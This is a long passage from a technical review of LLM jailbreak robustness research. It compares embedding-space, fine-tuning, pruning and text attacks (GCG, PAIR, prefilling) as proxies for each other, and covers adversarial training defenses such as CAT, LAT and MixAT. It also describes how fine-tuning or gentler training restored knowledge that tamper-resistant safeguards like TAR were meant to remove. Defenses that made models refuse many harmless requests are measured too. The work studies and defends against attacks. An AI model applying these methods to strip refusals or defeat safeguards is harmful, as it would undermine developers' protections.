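Che and colleagues also examined how much the 11 attacks had in common. They put the gains in a table with one row per model and one column per attack, then applied *principal component analysis*, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that can reproduce most of the table. For example, if GCG always gained twice as much as BEAST, one number per model would describe both columns. Three components explained 89 percent of the variation. The researchers conclude that a model's resistance to different attacks depends on a small number of factors, and that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

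The 89 percent figure is weaker support for using tampering as a stand-in than it seems. The five text attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other, so together they probably account for little more than one component. The analysis also gives more weight to attacks whose gains vary more, unless the columns are rescaled first, and the paper mentions no rescaling. An attack whose gains typically vary by 20 points contributes 100 times as much variance as one whose gains vary by 2 points. The 89 percent may therefore mostly describe the fine-tuning attacks, and the first component did separate adversarial fine-tuning from everything else.

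Elsewhere in the paper, Che and colleagues emphasize that the tampering attacks mostly correlated more weakly with each other and with the text attacks. They take this as a sign that tampering works through different mechanisms and can find weaknesses that text attacks miss. The two interpretations are compatible if the mechanisms partly overlap, but the more they differ, the less reason there is to expect a tampering attack to predict which models will fail against text attacks.

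Pruning and benign fine-tuning resembled text attacks more closely, especially gradient-free ones. Neither targets the hidden knowledge. Perhaps they measure how easily any disturbance to the model reverses unlearning, and a handwritten prompt may exploit the same fragility. If so, slightly damaging the weights could predict text attacks better than searching for the worst-case input vector.

### A text attack that most of the authors had never seen

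The five public text attacks are imperfect substitutes for unknown ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provided a stricter test with a private text attack. The co-authors who collaborated with the institute knew how the attack worked, but the other authors had no access to it.

All the correlations with the private attack were weaker. Che and colleagues name only pruning and benign fine-tuning as still clearly correlated with it, so the embedding and activation attacks apparently lost most of their predictive value. The bound from fine-tuning also failed more often, for 5 of the 65 models, whereas it had failed only once against the public attacks. Since the private attack is closer to a developer's situation, 5 in 65 is the more relevant failure rate.

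The institute also tested the models on its own biology questions. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP scores, so a model that did well on one would tend to do well on the other whatever the attack. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a line that predicted the institute's score from the WMDP score and measured how far each model was above or below it. Gains under tampering correlated only weakly with these differences, again except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering results can be informative about new attacks on the same test, but not necessarily about a new task.

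### Adding tampering to a set of text attacks

A developer will usually have some text attacks already, so a tampering attack is useful to the extent that it improves predictions made from those. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predicted the best text attack's gain from the gains of a few other attacks. They held out all the models from one unlearning method at a time, to simulate a new model from an unfamiliar training process, and also held out one text attack at a time. When the regressions used four predictors, including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

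For this comparison, the appendix reports an improvement of 0.05 to 0.1 in R², the share of variation explained. The improvement is small, and the method of comparison probably contributed to it. The higher figure is for the best of all possible combinations, including the text-only ones, so it could never have been lower than the text-only figure. With one text attack held out, there are 5 ways to choose four of the remaining text attacks and 330 ways to choose four attacks of any kind, so the best of the 330 will often beat the best of the 5 by luck.

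A list of the five best combinations of three attacks has the same problem. All five include a tampering attack, but so do about nine in ten of all possible combinations, so there is a 62 percent chance that five picked at random would all include one. The embedding attack is in two of the five, including the one with the smallest prediction error, which combines it with BEAST and PAIR.

Che and colleagues argue that the experiment understates how useful tampering is. GCG and AutoPrompt were the most effective text attacks, and their results had a correlation of 0.88, so a regression could predict one from the other. A new attack might not correlate so closely with any known attack. Their argument is plausible, and the same reasoning explains why tampering did not consistently help to predict the average text attack, as opposed to the strongest. But it means that the case for tampering depends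 on how well it predicts attacks unlike those in the experiment, and the private attack provides the only evidence about such an attack.

### Nine models trained to refuse

Removing a model's knowledge of biology is a different problem from training it to refuse requests, so Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine published versions of Llama 3 8B. Eight, including the circuit-breaker model, were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was trained to comply with every request. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT.

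Tampering broke all the safety-trained models. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five text attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception already complied without an attack, so attacks could increase its compliance only slightly. The tampering and text results were not clearly correlated, but nine models are too few to rule out a correlation in general. With so few models, it is also unsurprising that three components explained 96 percent of the variation.

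The researchers then tried Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that spreads a request over several turns of conversation. The success of the tampering attacks, which used only one turn, correlated well with Cascade's. But the tampering attacks tended not to beat Cascade, so they didn't provide the upper bound that they had for single-turn text attacks. Human testers had also broken the circuit-breaker model over several turns when automated single-turn attacks could not. A tester who wants an upper bound would have to give the tampered model as many turns as a real attacker has.

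### A cheap substitute for 727 prompts

Developers also need faster substitutes for known attacks, which take a long time to run. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested three on 33 open-weight models: an embedding-space attack, prefilling, and sending the harmful request unchanged, then checking one reply generated by always selecting the most probable next token.

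They compared these with six text attacks that together produced 727 prompts for every request. GCG supplied 250, AmpleGCG 200, a collection of handwritten jailbreaks 112, AutoDAN 100, BEAST 40 and PAIR 25. A request counted as a success if any prompt worked. With 300 requests per model, this came to more than 7 million attempts across all models.

With so many attempts, a judge that flagged only one in a thousand harmless replies could make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on about half the requests. Beyer and colleagues reduced this risk by counting a reply as harmful only if two classifiers both flagged it.

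The full set of text attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end GPU, compared with about 5 seconds for the embedding attack and 1 second for each of the other two methods. For all 300 requests, the text attacks took six days per model, the embedding attack 25 minutes, and plain requests 5 minutes. The paper's claim of a thousandfold saving therefore applies to plain requests, while the embedding attack was about 350 times faster than the text attacks.

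### Why plain requests ranked the models better

Beyer and colleagues measured agreement with both linear correlation and *rank correlation*. Linear correlation is high if the models' results on the stand-in and on the full set lie close to a straight line. Rank correlation considers only the order of the models. Suppose a stand-in succeeds on 0, 1, 2 and 60 percent of requests to four models, and the full set succeeds on 20, 50, 80 and 100 percent. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, but the points are far from a line, so the linear correlation is only 0.73.

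Plain requests succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on most models, and the exceptions were models that the full set of attacks broke on nearly every request. Yet across models from six families, the success rates of plain requests had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those of the full set. The correlation was 0.90 for what appears to be the embedding attack and 0.79 for prefilling. If there are no ties, the paper's values for Kendall's τ, another rank measure, mean that plain requests put just over 91 percent of model pairs in the same order as the full set did, the embedding attack just over 86 percent, and prefilling just over 80 percent.

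The embedding attack had the better linear fit because its success rates were higher and more spread out. Among versions of Llama 3 8B, plain requests had a linear correlation of 0.62, and both other methods did better. The paper's abstract gives a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94 for the two best stand-ins together, but no single method achieved both. The 0.87 seems to come from the embedding attack and the 0.94 from plain requests.

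The embedding attack ranked models better than plain requests did when testers sent fewer than 50 requests, and worse when they sent 50 or more. A small number of plain requests ranks models poorly because a robust model complies with very few of them. If a model complies with 2 percent of requests, a tester who sends ten has an 82 percent chance of seeing no harmful reply, and so can't distinguish it from a model that never complies. That chance falls to 36 percent with 50 requests and 0.2 percent with 300. Beyer and colleagues expect that testers will need more requests as models become more robust.

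But a fair comparison would also consider time, since a tester can send 50 plain requests in the 50 seconds that ten embedding attacks take. The embedding attack is therefore useful for ranking models mainly when suitable requests are scarce, for example in a specialized field where experts must write them. It is also better for estimating how often the full set of attacks would succeed, because a straight line fits its results more closely.

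Developers could also use a quick stand-in to decide when to stop training. Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers for different numbers of steps and compared the resulting versions. Success rates under all three stand-ins rose and fell roughly with those of the full set. The paper's main text says that plain requests ranked the versions significantly better than the other two did, but the chart's caption describes all three as similarly predictive.

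In this study, prediction means correlation across models that Beyer and colleagues had already attacked. They did not fit a line on some models and test its predictions on others, as Che and colleagues did, and they did not hold out an attack. The results show that a tester can save time on these six attacks. They provide little evidence about a seventh attack that works differently, and none about conversations with several turns.

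### Size, ancestry and mechanism

Both studies used small models. Che and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion parameters. Beyer and colleagues describe theirs as having fewer than 10 billion, although their list includes Mistral Nemo (12 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). Neither study shows whether the correlations hold for much larger models with more extensive safety training, whose developers would benefit most from a stand-in.

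Most of the models were also closely related. Che and colleagues list their reliance on a single original model as a limitation. Beyer and colleagues covered more families, but over half of their models belong to the Llama 3 family, and several others are versions of Mistral 7B. Related models can fail in the same ways because they share most of their weights. A correlation among them is good evidence for a developer comparing versions of one model, which is a common task, but weaker evidence about a model from a different company. The best evidence for that case is the comparison across six families, where plain requests were a better predictor than the embedding attack.

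The embedding attack in *Fast Proxies* was also more similar to the text attacks it was used to predict than the one on unlearned models was. GCG, which supplied a third of the 727 prompts, uses gradients to make a target string more likely, as embedding attacks normally do. A model that resists one may well resist the other for the same reason. The handwritten jailbreaks don't share this method, and the paper does not report how well the stand-ins predicted each of the six attacks.

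Results from other experiments suggest that the strength of the embedding attack also matters. The 2024 soft-prompt attack always succeeded, so its results couldn't show that Llama 2 resists GCG much better than Vicuna and Mistral do. Similarly, circuit breakers made Gemma 2 9B much more resistant to the text attack PEZ but hardly changed the success rate of an embedding attack.

A weaker embedding attack better predicted which models would fail against text attacks in experiments by Simko and colleagues on Llama 3 8B. It succeeded on 66 to 100 percent of requests, depending on the defense, and ranked the undefended model and four defended ones in nearly the same order as the text attack REINFORCE-GCG did. The rank correlation is 0.9 when HarmBench's judge scores both attacks, and 0.8 when StrongREJECT scores the embedding attack instead. The evidence is limited because there are only five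 models, all with the same ancestor, and two settings of the embedding attack ranked circuit breakers and RepBend in opposite orders.

A stress test should use the strongest possible embedding attack, but ranking models requires an attack that fails on some requests, and the ranking may depend on how the tester weakens it. Beyer and colleagues list their settings for plain requests and prefilling but not for the embedding attack, so another group would struggle to produce comparable scores.

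Combining the TamperBench results of Hossain and colleagues with text attacks on the same models could help test whether vulnerability to text attacks can be predicted beyond the Llama family. But TamperBench keeps the most harmful result for each model, so it is better suited to finding an upper bound than to ranking models. A study of prediction would probably also need the results from the weaker settings.

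## Training models to withstand continuous perturbations

Developers can use embedding-space attacks to strengthen a model as well as test it, through adversarial training like that used on text classifiers. As with the classifiers, the attacks used in training have a size limit. The trained model might still fail against text attacks, which were not part of its training, or against embedding-space attacks that exceed the limit.

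### An attack inside every training step

Adversarial training of chat models has the same *min-max* objective as FreeLB. An inner step finds the allowed perturbation that does the most damage to the current model, and an outer step trains the model to behave well under it. Each update changes the model, so old perturbations may stop working and training needs new ones.

Generating new text attacks during training takes a lot of computation. R2D2, a defense published with HarmBench, trains on GCG suffixes. It runs only five GCG steps at a time, but each step tests 512 texts, so one attack needs 2,570 passes through the model. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturb the embeddings instead, using ten signed gradient steps that need ten forward and ten backward passes.

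*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) reports that a full run of its method, *continuous adversarial training* (CAT), took 234,000 passes through the model. R2D2 took 165.6 million, about 700 times as many, partly because it attacked about ten times as many training examples. The difference in computing time seems smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which presents a later defense, estimates 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 on a 7-billion-parameter model and about 13 for CAT. GPUs can process many of the candidate texts from R2D2's attack, GCG, at once, which is probably why counting passes exaggerates the gap.

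### The loss and the size limit

FreeLB's inner step makes the correct label less probable. A chat model can fail in many ways, so CAT's inner step looks for the perturbation δ that makes one particular harmful reply ŷ to the request x most probable. The outer step then minimizes

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

The first term makes a fixed refusal y, "Sorry, I can't do that", more probable under attack. The second makes the harmful reply less probable. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u), without any attack, to keep it useful.

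Suppose that under attack the refusal has a probability of 10 percent and the harmful reply 50 percent. The first two terms then add up to 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61. If training changes these probabilities to 90 and 1 percent, the sum is 0.11 − 4.61 = −4.50. Reducing the probability of the harmful reply further, from 1 to 0.01 percent, would lower the loss by another 4.6 with little practical benefit. In early experiments, the second term tended to dominate the loss in this way, and models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each of the first two terms, below which further improvement barely reduces the total loss.

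Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version, p₀:

h = log[p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log[p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

and minimizes (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2. The refusal, relative to the harmful reply, should then be e², or about 7.4, times as probable under attack as it was in the original model without an attack. Overshooting this value raises the loss again, so the model gains nothing from ever stronger refusals.

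The size limit ε applies to each token separately. Depending on the model, a token's vector could move by 5 to 30 percent of the average length of the model's token embeddings. As with text classifiers, the limit keeps the perturbation from changing the meaning of the input. In tests on Gemma, larger values of ε made the model more resistant to GCG but less useful. An appendix describes the opposite effect, probably by mistake. The smaller limits are probably too tight to turn any token into another, so any resistance to text attacks has to come from generalization.

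### Success rates of text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models on 40 HarmBench requests, so one request changes a model's attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The table gives attack success rates in percent, scores out of 10 on the conversation test MT-Bench, and the percentage of 40 simple harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
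|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 5.8 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 4.6 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 4.6 | 100 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 8.1 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 7.4 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 6.7 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 5.8 | 100 |
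| Zephyr 7B | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 7.3 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 99 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 5.7 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 6.3 | 97.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 95 |

(The original table labels the Zephyr result as CAPO, but the paper's text attributes it to CAT.)

CAT protected every model fairly well against GCG. Against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, it did not protect Phi-3 and protected Mistral only a little. GCG leaves the request intact and adds a suffix, so a model trained on slightly altered versions of the request may still recognize it. A rewritten request shares few of the original's tokens and may differ in length.

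Most of the gain comes from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 with CAPO's loss but no attacks, the number of requests on which GCG succeeded changed by only one, up or down. Training with one gradient step per attack protected Gemma about as well as training with ten.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under continuous attacks and the loss under GCG, and suggest that continuous attacks could replace GCG in testing. However, the p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all of which were versions of Gemma.

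### Refusals of harmless requests

Scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell by at most 3.6 points, but the test can miss refusals because testers normally run it without the chat template, the markers that indicate a conversation with a user. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the template, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 questions and the R2D2 version refused 308.

R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their grammar. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions.

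CAT has a similar problem on a harder test, although it looks much better in the table. *MixAT* tested the published CAT version of Zephyr on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusals. The model answered 51 percent of them, compared with 99 percent for the original model. *MixAT* also reports that PAIR succeeded on 42.5 percent of HarmBench requests to the CAT model, compared with 10 percent in the other study. Each study used 40 requests, though perhaps not the same ones, and PAIR's results vary because another language model writes its prompts.

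### Perturbing activations instead of embeddings

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) searches for adversarial perturbations to the model's hidden activations rather than its inputs. Its proponents hope deeper layers represent requests more abstractly, so that one perturbation there can correspond to many different inputs.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted version of latent adversarial training (LAT). The attack makes the desired output less probable, so developers need no examples of the failure they want to prevent. In the journal version, Casper et al. (2025) report that LAT usually did better than ordinary adversarial training against new attacks and on clean data, in tests on image classification, text classification and text generation.

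Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack targeted by optimizing it to produce a harmful reply. They combined LAT with refusal training and embedding perturbations like those in CAT. On Llama 2 7B, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used over 700 times fewer passes, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, extra refusal training without perturbations cut GCG's success rate from 19.7 to 3.9 percent, and adding both embedding and latent perturbations cut it to 0.9 percent. Prefilling's success rate fell from 48.8 to 13.5 percent with refusal training alone and to 6.8 percent with the perturbations added. PAIR's rose from 8.9 to 14.3 percent with refusal training alone but fell to 3.3 percent with the perturbations. The full method lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points and left compliance with harmless requests almost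 unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test embedding perturbations alone on Llama 3, so these figures don't isolate the contribution of latent adversarial training (LAT).

LAT helped more clearly with backdoors, where the defender doesn't know the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues rated replies with a reward model that gives safer replies higher scores. In one model, replies to requests with the trigger scored −10.1 before training, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.5 after the same training with LAT. LAT also slowed the return of deleted knowledge after unlearning. Repeated training on two examples recovered 75 percent of the lost accuracy without LAT and 60 percent with it.

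They also warn that LAT is hard to tune, because the training data, the layers and the perturbation size all affect the result. *MixAT* reports the same difficulty, as its researchers could not reproduce the robustness of the published Llama 3 model using the official code.

### Starting from reworded requests

MixAT tries to fix CAT's weakness against rewording. It uses PAP, a method that rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. The set of allowed inputs is

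{ x′ + δ : x′ is a rewording of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

So the inner step searches near a text that is already a jailbreak attempt. By default, half the training batches start from rewordings and half from plain requests.

The researchers tested each model with plain requests and six text attacks, and counted a request as broken if either the plain version or any attack worked. The attacks were PAP, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP (a method similar to PAIR), and handwritten jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of 40 HarmBench requests broken and, after the slash, the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests answered. The researchers trained the CAT and LAT models themselves.

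| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 99 | 90 / 98 | 100 / 99 |
| CAT | 67.5 / 50 | 82.5 / 48 | 92.5 / 52 |
| LAT | 97.5 / 93 | 67.5 / 84 | 75 / 79 |
| Rewordings only | 77.5 / 94 | 70 / 84 | 85 / 72 |
| MixAT | 15 / 74 | 25 / 40 | 15 / 40 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 7.5 / 56 | 15 / 48 | 5 / 47 |

After CAT, Llama 3 refused half the harmless requests but was hardly better at resisting an attacker who tries every attack. As before, CAT worked against some attacks and not others. GCG's success rate fell from 47.5 to 7.5 percent and that of handwritten jailbreaks from 82.5 to 5 percent, but TAP's stayed at 47.5 percent and PAIR's rose from 67.5 to 70 percent.

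MixAT reduced the success rates of TAP and PAIR to 7.5 percent or less on Zephyr and Qwen2.5 14B, even though it trained only on PAP's rewordings. Training separately on rewordings and on perturbed plain requests was less effective than training on perturbed rewordings. It let attacks succeed on 22.5 percent of requests on Zephyr and 37.5 percent on Llama 3.

A further experiment supports generating fresh attacks during training. When the researchers instead generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests on which attacks succeeded roughly doubled, to 25 percent on Zephyr and 52.5 percent on Llama 3.

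MixAT makes models much less useful. Llama 3 with MixAT answered only 40 percent of XSTest, so part of its robustness may come from refusing anything that sounds dangerous. The published LAT version of Llama 3 answered 64 percent, but attacks broke it on 40 percent of requests. On Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model in the study, MixAT cut the share of requests on which attacks broke the model from 100 to 7.5 percent, but it also cut the share of XSTest answered from 99 to 47 percent.

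### Grading attacks by dimension

None of the attacks in these comparisons was in embedding space. Comparing defenses against embedding-space attacks requires an attack that sometimes fails. Limiting the size of the attack's changes does not easily produce one, because unrestricted attacks can succeed with very small changes. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* therefore limited the share of each vector that the attack could change.

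Fort's scaling law suggests that this limit alone is weak. With Pythia-1.4B's attack multiplier of 128, an attacker who controls 1/32 of each vector in a seven-token request could determine 128 × 7 / 32 = 28 output tokens. The attack in this study targeted only the first 16 tokens of a harmful reply. Gemma probably has a different multiplier, but the estimate fits the results. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks that controlled 1/32 of each vector beat the older defenses more often than attacks with full control beat AdLIRA, the paper's adversarial method.

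AdLIRA also uses min-max training, but it doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. Its inner step retrains the early layers, so the attack's changes must work across many requests while the model still behaves normally on harmless ones. On Gemma 2 2B, AdLIRA cut the success rate of the embedding-space attack from 87 to 10 percent, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 5.9 points. On the 9B model, the MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points, but about half the attacks still succeeded.

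Even the attacks with "full control" ignored gradient entries below a fixed threshold. This could favor a defense that only makes gradients small, because the attack would stop moving even if a good perturbation existed. The threshold was five times as high for the 2B model, which may partly explain its better result. Signed steps, or a threshold scaled to each model's gradients, would make the comparison fairer. The study also left out CAT and LAT, so it does not show how they would rank.

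### Attacks without a size limit

As a sanity check, Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their own models with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The loss on the harmful target fell to nearly zero for every model, well below the level at which a model starts complying with all the harmful requests. When the attack had to stay within ε, the trained models resisted better than the originals. Training therefore made the models safer against small perturbations of each request, but larger ones could still produce harmful replies.

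The check measured only the loss, so many of the replies may have been useless to an attacker, as in the tests by Simko and colleagues. Even so, none of these studies shows that a bounded defense reliably withstands an unbounded attack.

Training against bounded perturbations is most useful for models that outsiders can reach only through text. It protects these models well against optimized suffixes and, if the training data includes rewordings, against many rewritten requests, but they may also refuse many harmless requests. It protects a published model much less, because someone running their own copy can use perturbations larger than ε, the bound used in training.

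## Embedding attacks compared with fine-tuning of open weights

One argument is that embedding-space attacks add no risk because publishing a model's weights already exposes it to a worse attack. Nearly everyone who can feed vectors to a model also holds its weights, and so can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. According to this argument, fine-tuning takes little computation, has a lasting effect and works at least as well as optimizing input vectors.

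Researchers agree that fine-tuning easily removes refusals. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which a few training steps were enough. It can also happen by accident. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on passages from ordinary books, the models became more willing to answer harmful requests while losing little ability. Claims about how embedding attacks and fine-tuning compare in strength, cost and access are less certain.

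### Success rates on harmful requests

Schwinn and colleagues compared the two attacks on Llama 2 7B and found that the embedding attack worked better. They fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful conversations from a collection Anthropic had published, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also compresses the model's original weights. After 50 training steps, the model gave harmful replies to 88.8 percent of the requests in the half of HarmBench used for testing. The universal embedding attack, which they optimized on the other half, reached the same rate after 9 steps and 91.6 percent after 20.

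The final difference is only two or three requests, since the test half contained about 100 at most. The step counts are also a poor measure of computation. If each step of the universal attack covers about 100 requests, 9 steps process about 900. The fine-tuning run processed 10 conversations per step on each GPU, so its 50 steps covered 500 conversations on one GPU or 2,000 on four. Schwinn and colleagues give no results for fewer than 50 steps, so fine-tuning may have reached 88.8 percent earlier. If their software inserted the target string at the start of each reply under the embedding attack, the fine-tuned model probably did not have that advantage.

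They also point out that the embedding attack needs no examples of harmful replies, though the universal version did use half the HarmBench requests, each with a target opening. The advantage is small, because anyone can download collections of harmful replies.

In TamperBench, a 2026 benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, fine-tuning was more effective than the embedding attack. On StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, the 21 models averaged 0.81 after harmful LoRA fine-tuning and 0.82 after harmful fine-tuning of all the weights. The highest average, 0.84, came from a form of *jailbreak-tuning*, which trains a model on harmful examples that all contain the same jailbreak wording. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The embedding attack raised the scores of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters much less than fine-tuning did.

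However, the fine-tuning attacks had the advantage of more tuning in this comparison. According to the paper's appendix, the search over 40 settings left out the embedding attack, which used a single published configuration. Hossain and colleagues explain that they left it out because each embedding run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack. Schwinn and colleagues had done roughly the reverse. They tried four optimization rules for the embedding attack but reported only one fine-tuning setup, and in both studies the attack with more tuning did better.

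Fine-tuning also works on larger models. With 64 harmful examples, LoRA brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, higher than the 8-billion-parameter versions reached. The embedding attack by Schwinn and colleagues also worked on Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage in recovering knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. In tests by Che and colleagues, it usually recovered far more biology knowledge than the embedding attack, although their embedding attack had a size limit. Fine-tuning can also teach a model things it never knew. An attacker can train the model on a large set of technical papers, while a few vectors can hold only a small part of their content.

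### Computation and reuse

Schwinn and colleagues report that the embedding attack needed significantly less memory than fine-tuning. They give the figure as 25 percent, which could mean that the attack used a quarter of the memory or a quarter less.

A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes. Training every weight with Adam, the usual optimizer, requires a gradient and two running averages for each one, or another 42 gigabytes at the same precision. An attack that optimizes 20 embedding vectors of 4,096 numbers each stores these values for only about 82,000 numbers, so it needs much less memory than full fine-tuning. But fine-tuning with QLoRA also avoids most of the extra storage, and both QLoRA and the embedding attack have to work backward through every layer, so few attackers will have a computer that can run one but not the other.

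Which attack takes less computation depends on the number of requests. An attacker has to repeat an individual embedding attack for every request, but can fine-tune the model once and then ask anything. If an embedding attack on 300 requests takes 7.5 times as much computation as one fine-tuning run, each request takes a fortieth of a run, so the embedding attack takes less computation for fewer than 40 requests. A universal attack avoids this repetition because the same vectors work on new requests.

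An attacker can also save and share a universal attack, as engineers do with the results of prompt tuning, because its 20 vectors fit in a file of about 160 kilobytes. But the file works only with that model, or perhaps a close relative, and only in software that accepts vectors as input. A fine-tuned model, or one whose weights the attacker has edited to remove the refusal direction, runs in any ordinary chat program. Changing the weights is therefore more practical for someone who wants to distribute an uncensored model.

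An attacker who leaves the weights unchanged keeps the model's full abilities on every request that doesn't include the vectors, while careless fine-tuning can ruin the model. When Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful fine-tuning setting regardless of side effects, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59 to 18 percent. They could usually avoid such damage by trying several settings, since all 21 models had a highly harmful setting that lowered the score by no more than a tenth of its original value. Leaving the weights unchanged would also let an operator add a soft prompt to every request while still showing an auditor the developer's original model file.

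### Vectors without the weights

The argument assumes that only people who hold the weights can supply vectors. Serving software is making this less true. An earlier version of vLLM accepted vectors only through its text-completion interface, but its documentation now also lists the chat interface. NVIDIA's Dynamo accepts vectors too. AWS documents the feature for vLLM on its own AI chips and suggests using it when another program, such as an image encoder, has already computed the vectors. These manuals show that operators can allow this, but not how many do.

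If the server runs an unmodified open-weight model, a client gains little by attacking it, because the client could download the model and fine-tune it. The main benefit would be using someone else's hardware to run a model too large for their own. To optimize the vectors, the client would still have to run the model somewhere to compute gradients, perhaps on GPUs rented for a short time. An attack that used random noise instead would need only the embedding matrix.

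The client could gain more from a server that runs a privately modified model. For example, a company might fine-tune a Llama model on internal documents and train it not to disclose them. An attacker could learn nothing about those documents by fine-tuning the public Llama model, which was not trained on them, but might extract some of their contents by sending vectors to the company's server. The attacker would have to optimize the vectors on the public model, and they might not work on the private one. Soft prompts did not transfer between the models in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, but a model and its fine-tuned version may be much more alike.

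Image inputs give outsiders similar control on many more services. A model that accepts images converts each one into vectors and places them among the token embeddings. The user can't set these vectors directly but can change every pixel in small steps. An image made of 150,000 8-bit numbers holds 1.2 million bits, compared with about 17 for a token, although the encoder discards much of the image's information. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues used gradients to alter images so that models would produce text they had been trained to avoid.

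Computing those gradients requires the weights, so someone attacking a closed model would have to optimize the image on an open model and rely on transfer, as with text suffixes. Image inputs therefore allow some continuous control without the target's weights, but not the precise optimization that makes embedding attacks so effective. For a downloaded model, the image adds nothing, because the attacker can already set the vectors directly.

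### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

The argument would also fail if developers could block fine-tuning, because embedding attacks might then be a way around the block. *Tamper-resistant* safeguards are meant to survive changes to the weights. TAR minimizes

E_a[L_safe(a(θ))] + λL_keep(θ)

Here θ is the weights, a is a simulated fine-tuning attack, and a(θ) is the weights after the attack. The first term is low if the attacked model still behaves safely, and the second preserves ordinary abilities. SEAM, a later method, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model. It trains the weights so that the gradient for harmful text, g_h, points away from the gradient for ordinary text, g_k.

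Suppose the loss gradient is g_h = (3, 4) on harmful text and g_k = (−4, −3) on ordinary text. Their cosine similarity is −24/25, or −0.96. A fine-tuning step of −0.01g_h lowers the loss on harmful text by about 0.25 but raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.24. The attacker gets a model that is more compliant but worse at ordinary tasks.

An embedding attack does not change θ, so it triggers neither this damage nor anything that TAR has trained to happen after the weights change. The design of either method gives no reason to expect the model to resist altered vectors, though any refusal training it also received might.

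These safeguards often fail to stop fine-tuning itself. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes its method, TAR, as the first to withstand the paper's rigorous red-teaming. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the paper's fine-tuning attacks on the published model, which was supposed to have lost hazardous biology knowledge. The paper had reported that two of these attacks left accuracy on the WMDP biology questions near the level of guessing and that the third raised it to about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, and the best run of each attack exceeded 60 percent.

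Researchers traced part of TAR's apparent strength to very large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which probably caused updates that wrecked the model. A gentler start to training avoided the problem and consistently restored the knowledge TAR was meant to suppress. The original evaluation made this hard to notice because its main result was an average over 28 attacks, even though an attacker needs only the best one. Of those attacks, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same biology data with different settings.

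Fine-tuning on text that TAR was not supposed to affect also restored much of the accuracy, so the model had evidently kept the knowledge. An early version of the model scored above 45 percent with no change to its weights when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the usual chat format and had GPT-4o or a person pick out the answer from the reply. The developers' later version no longer had this weakness, but it responded badly to harmless biology questions.

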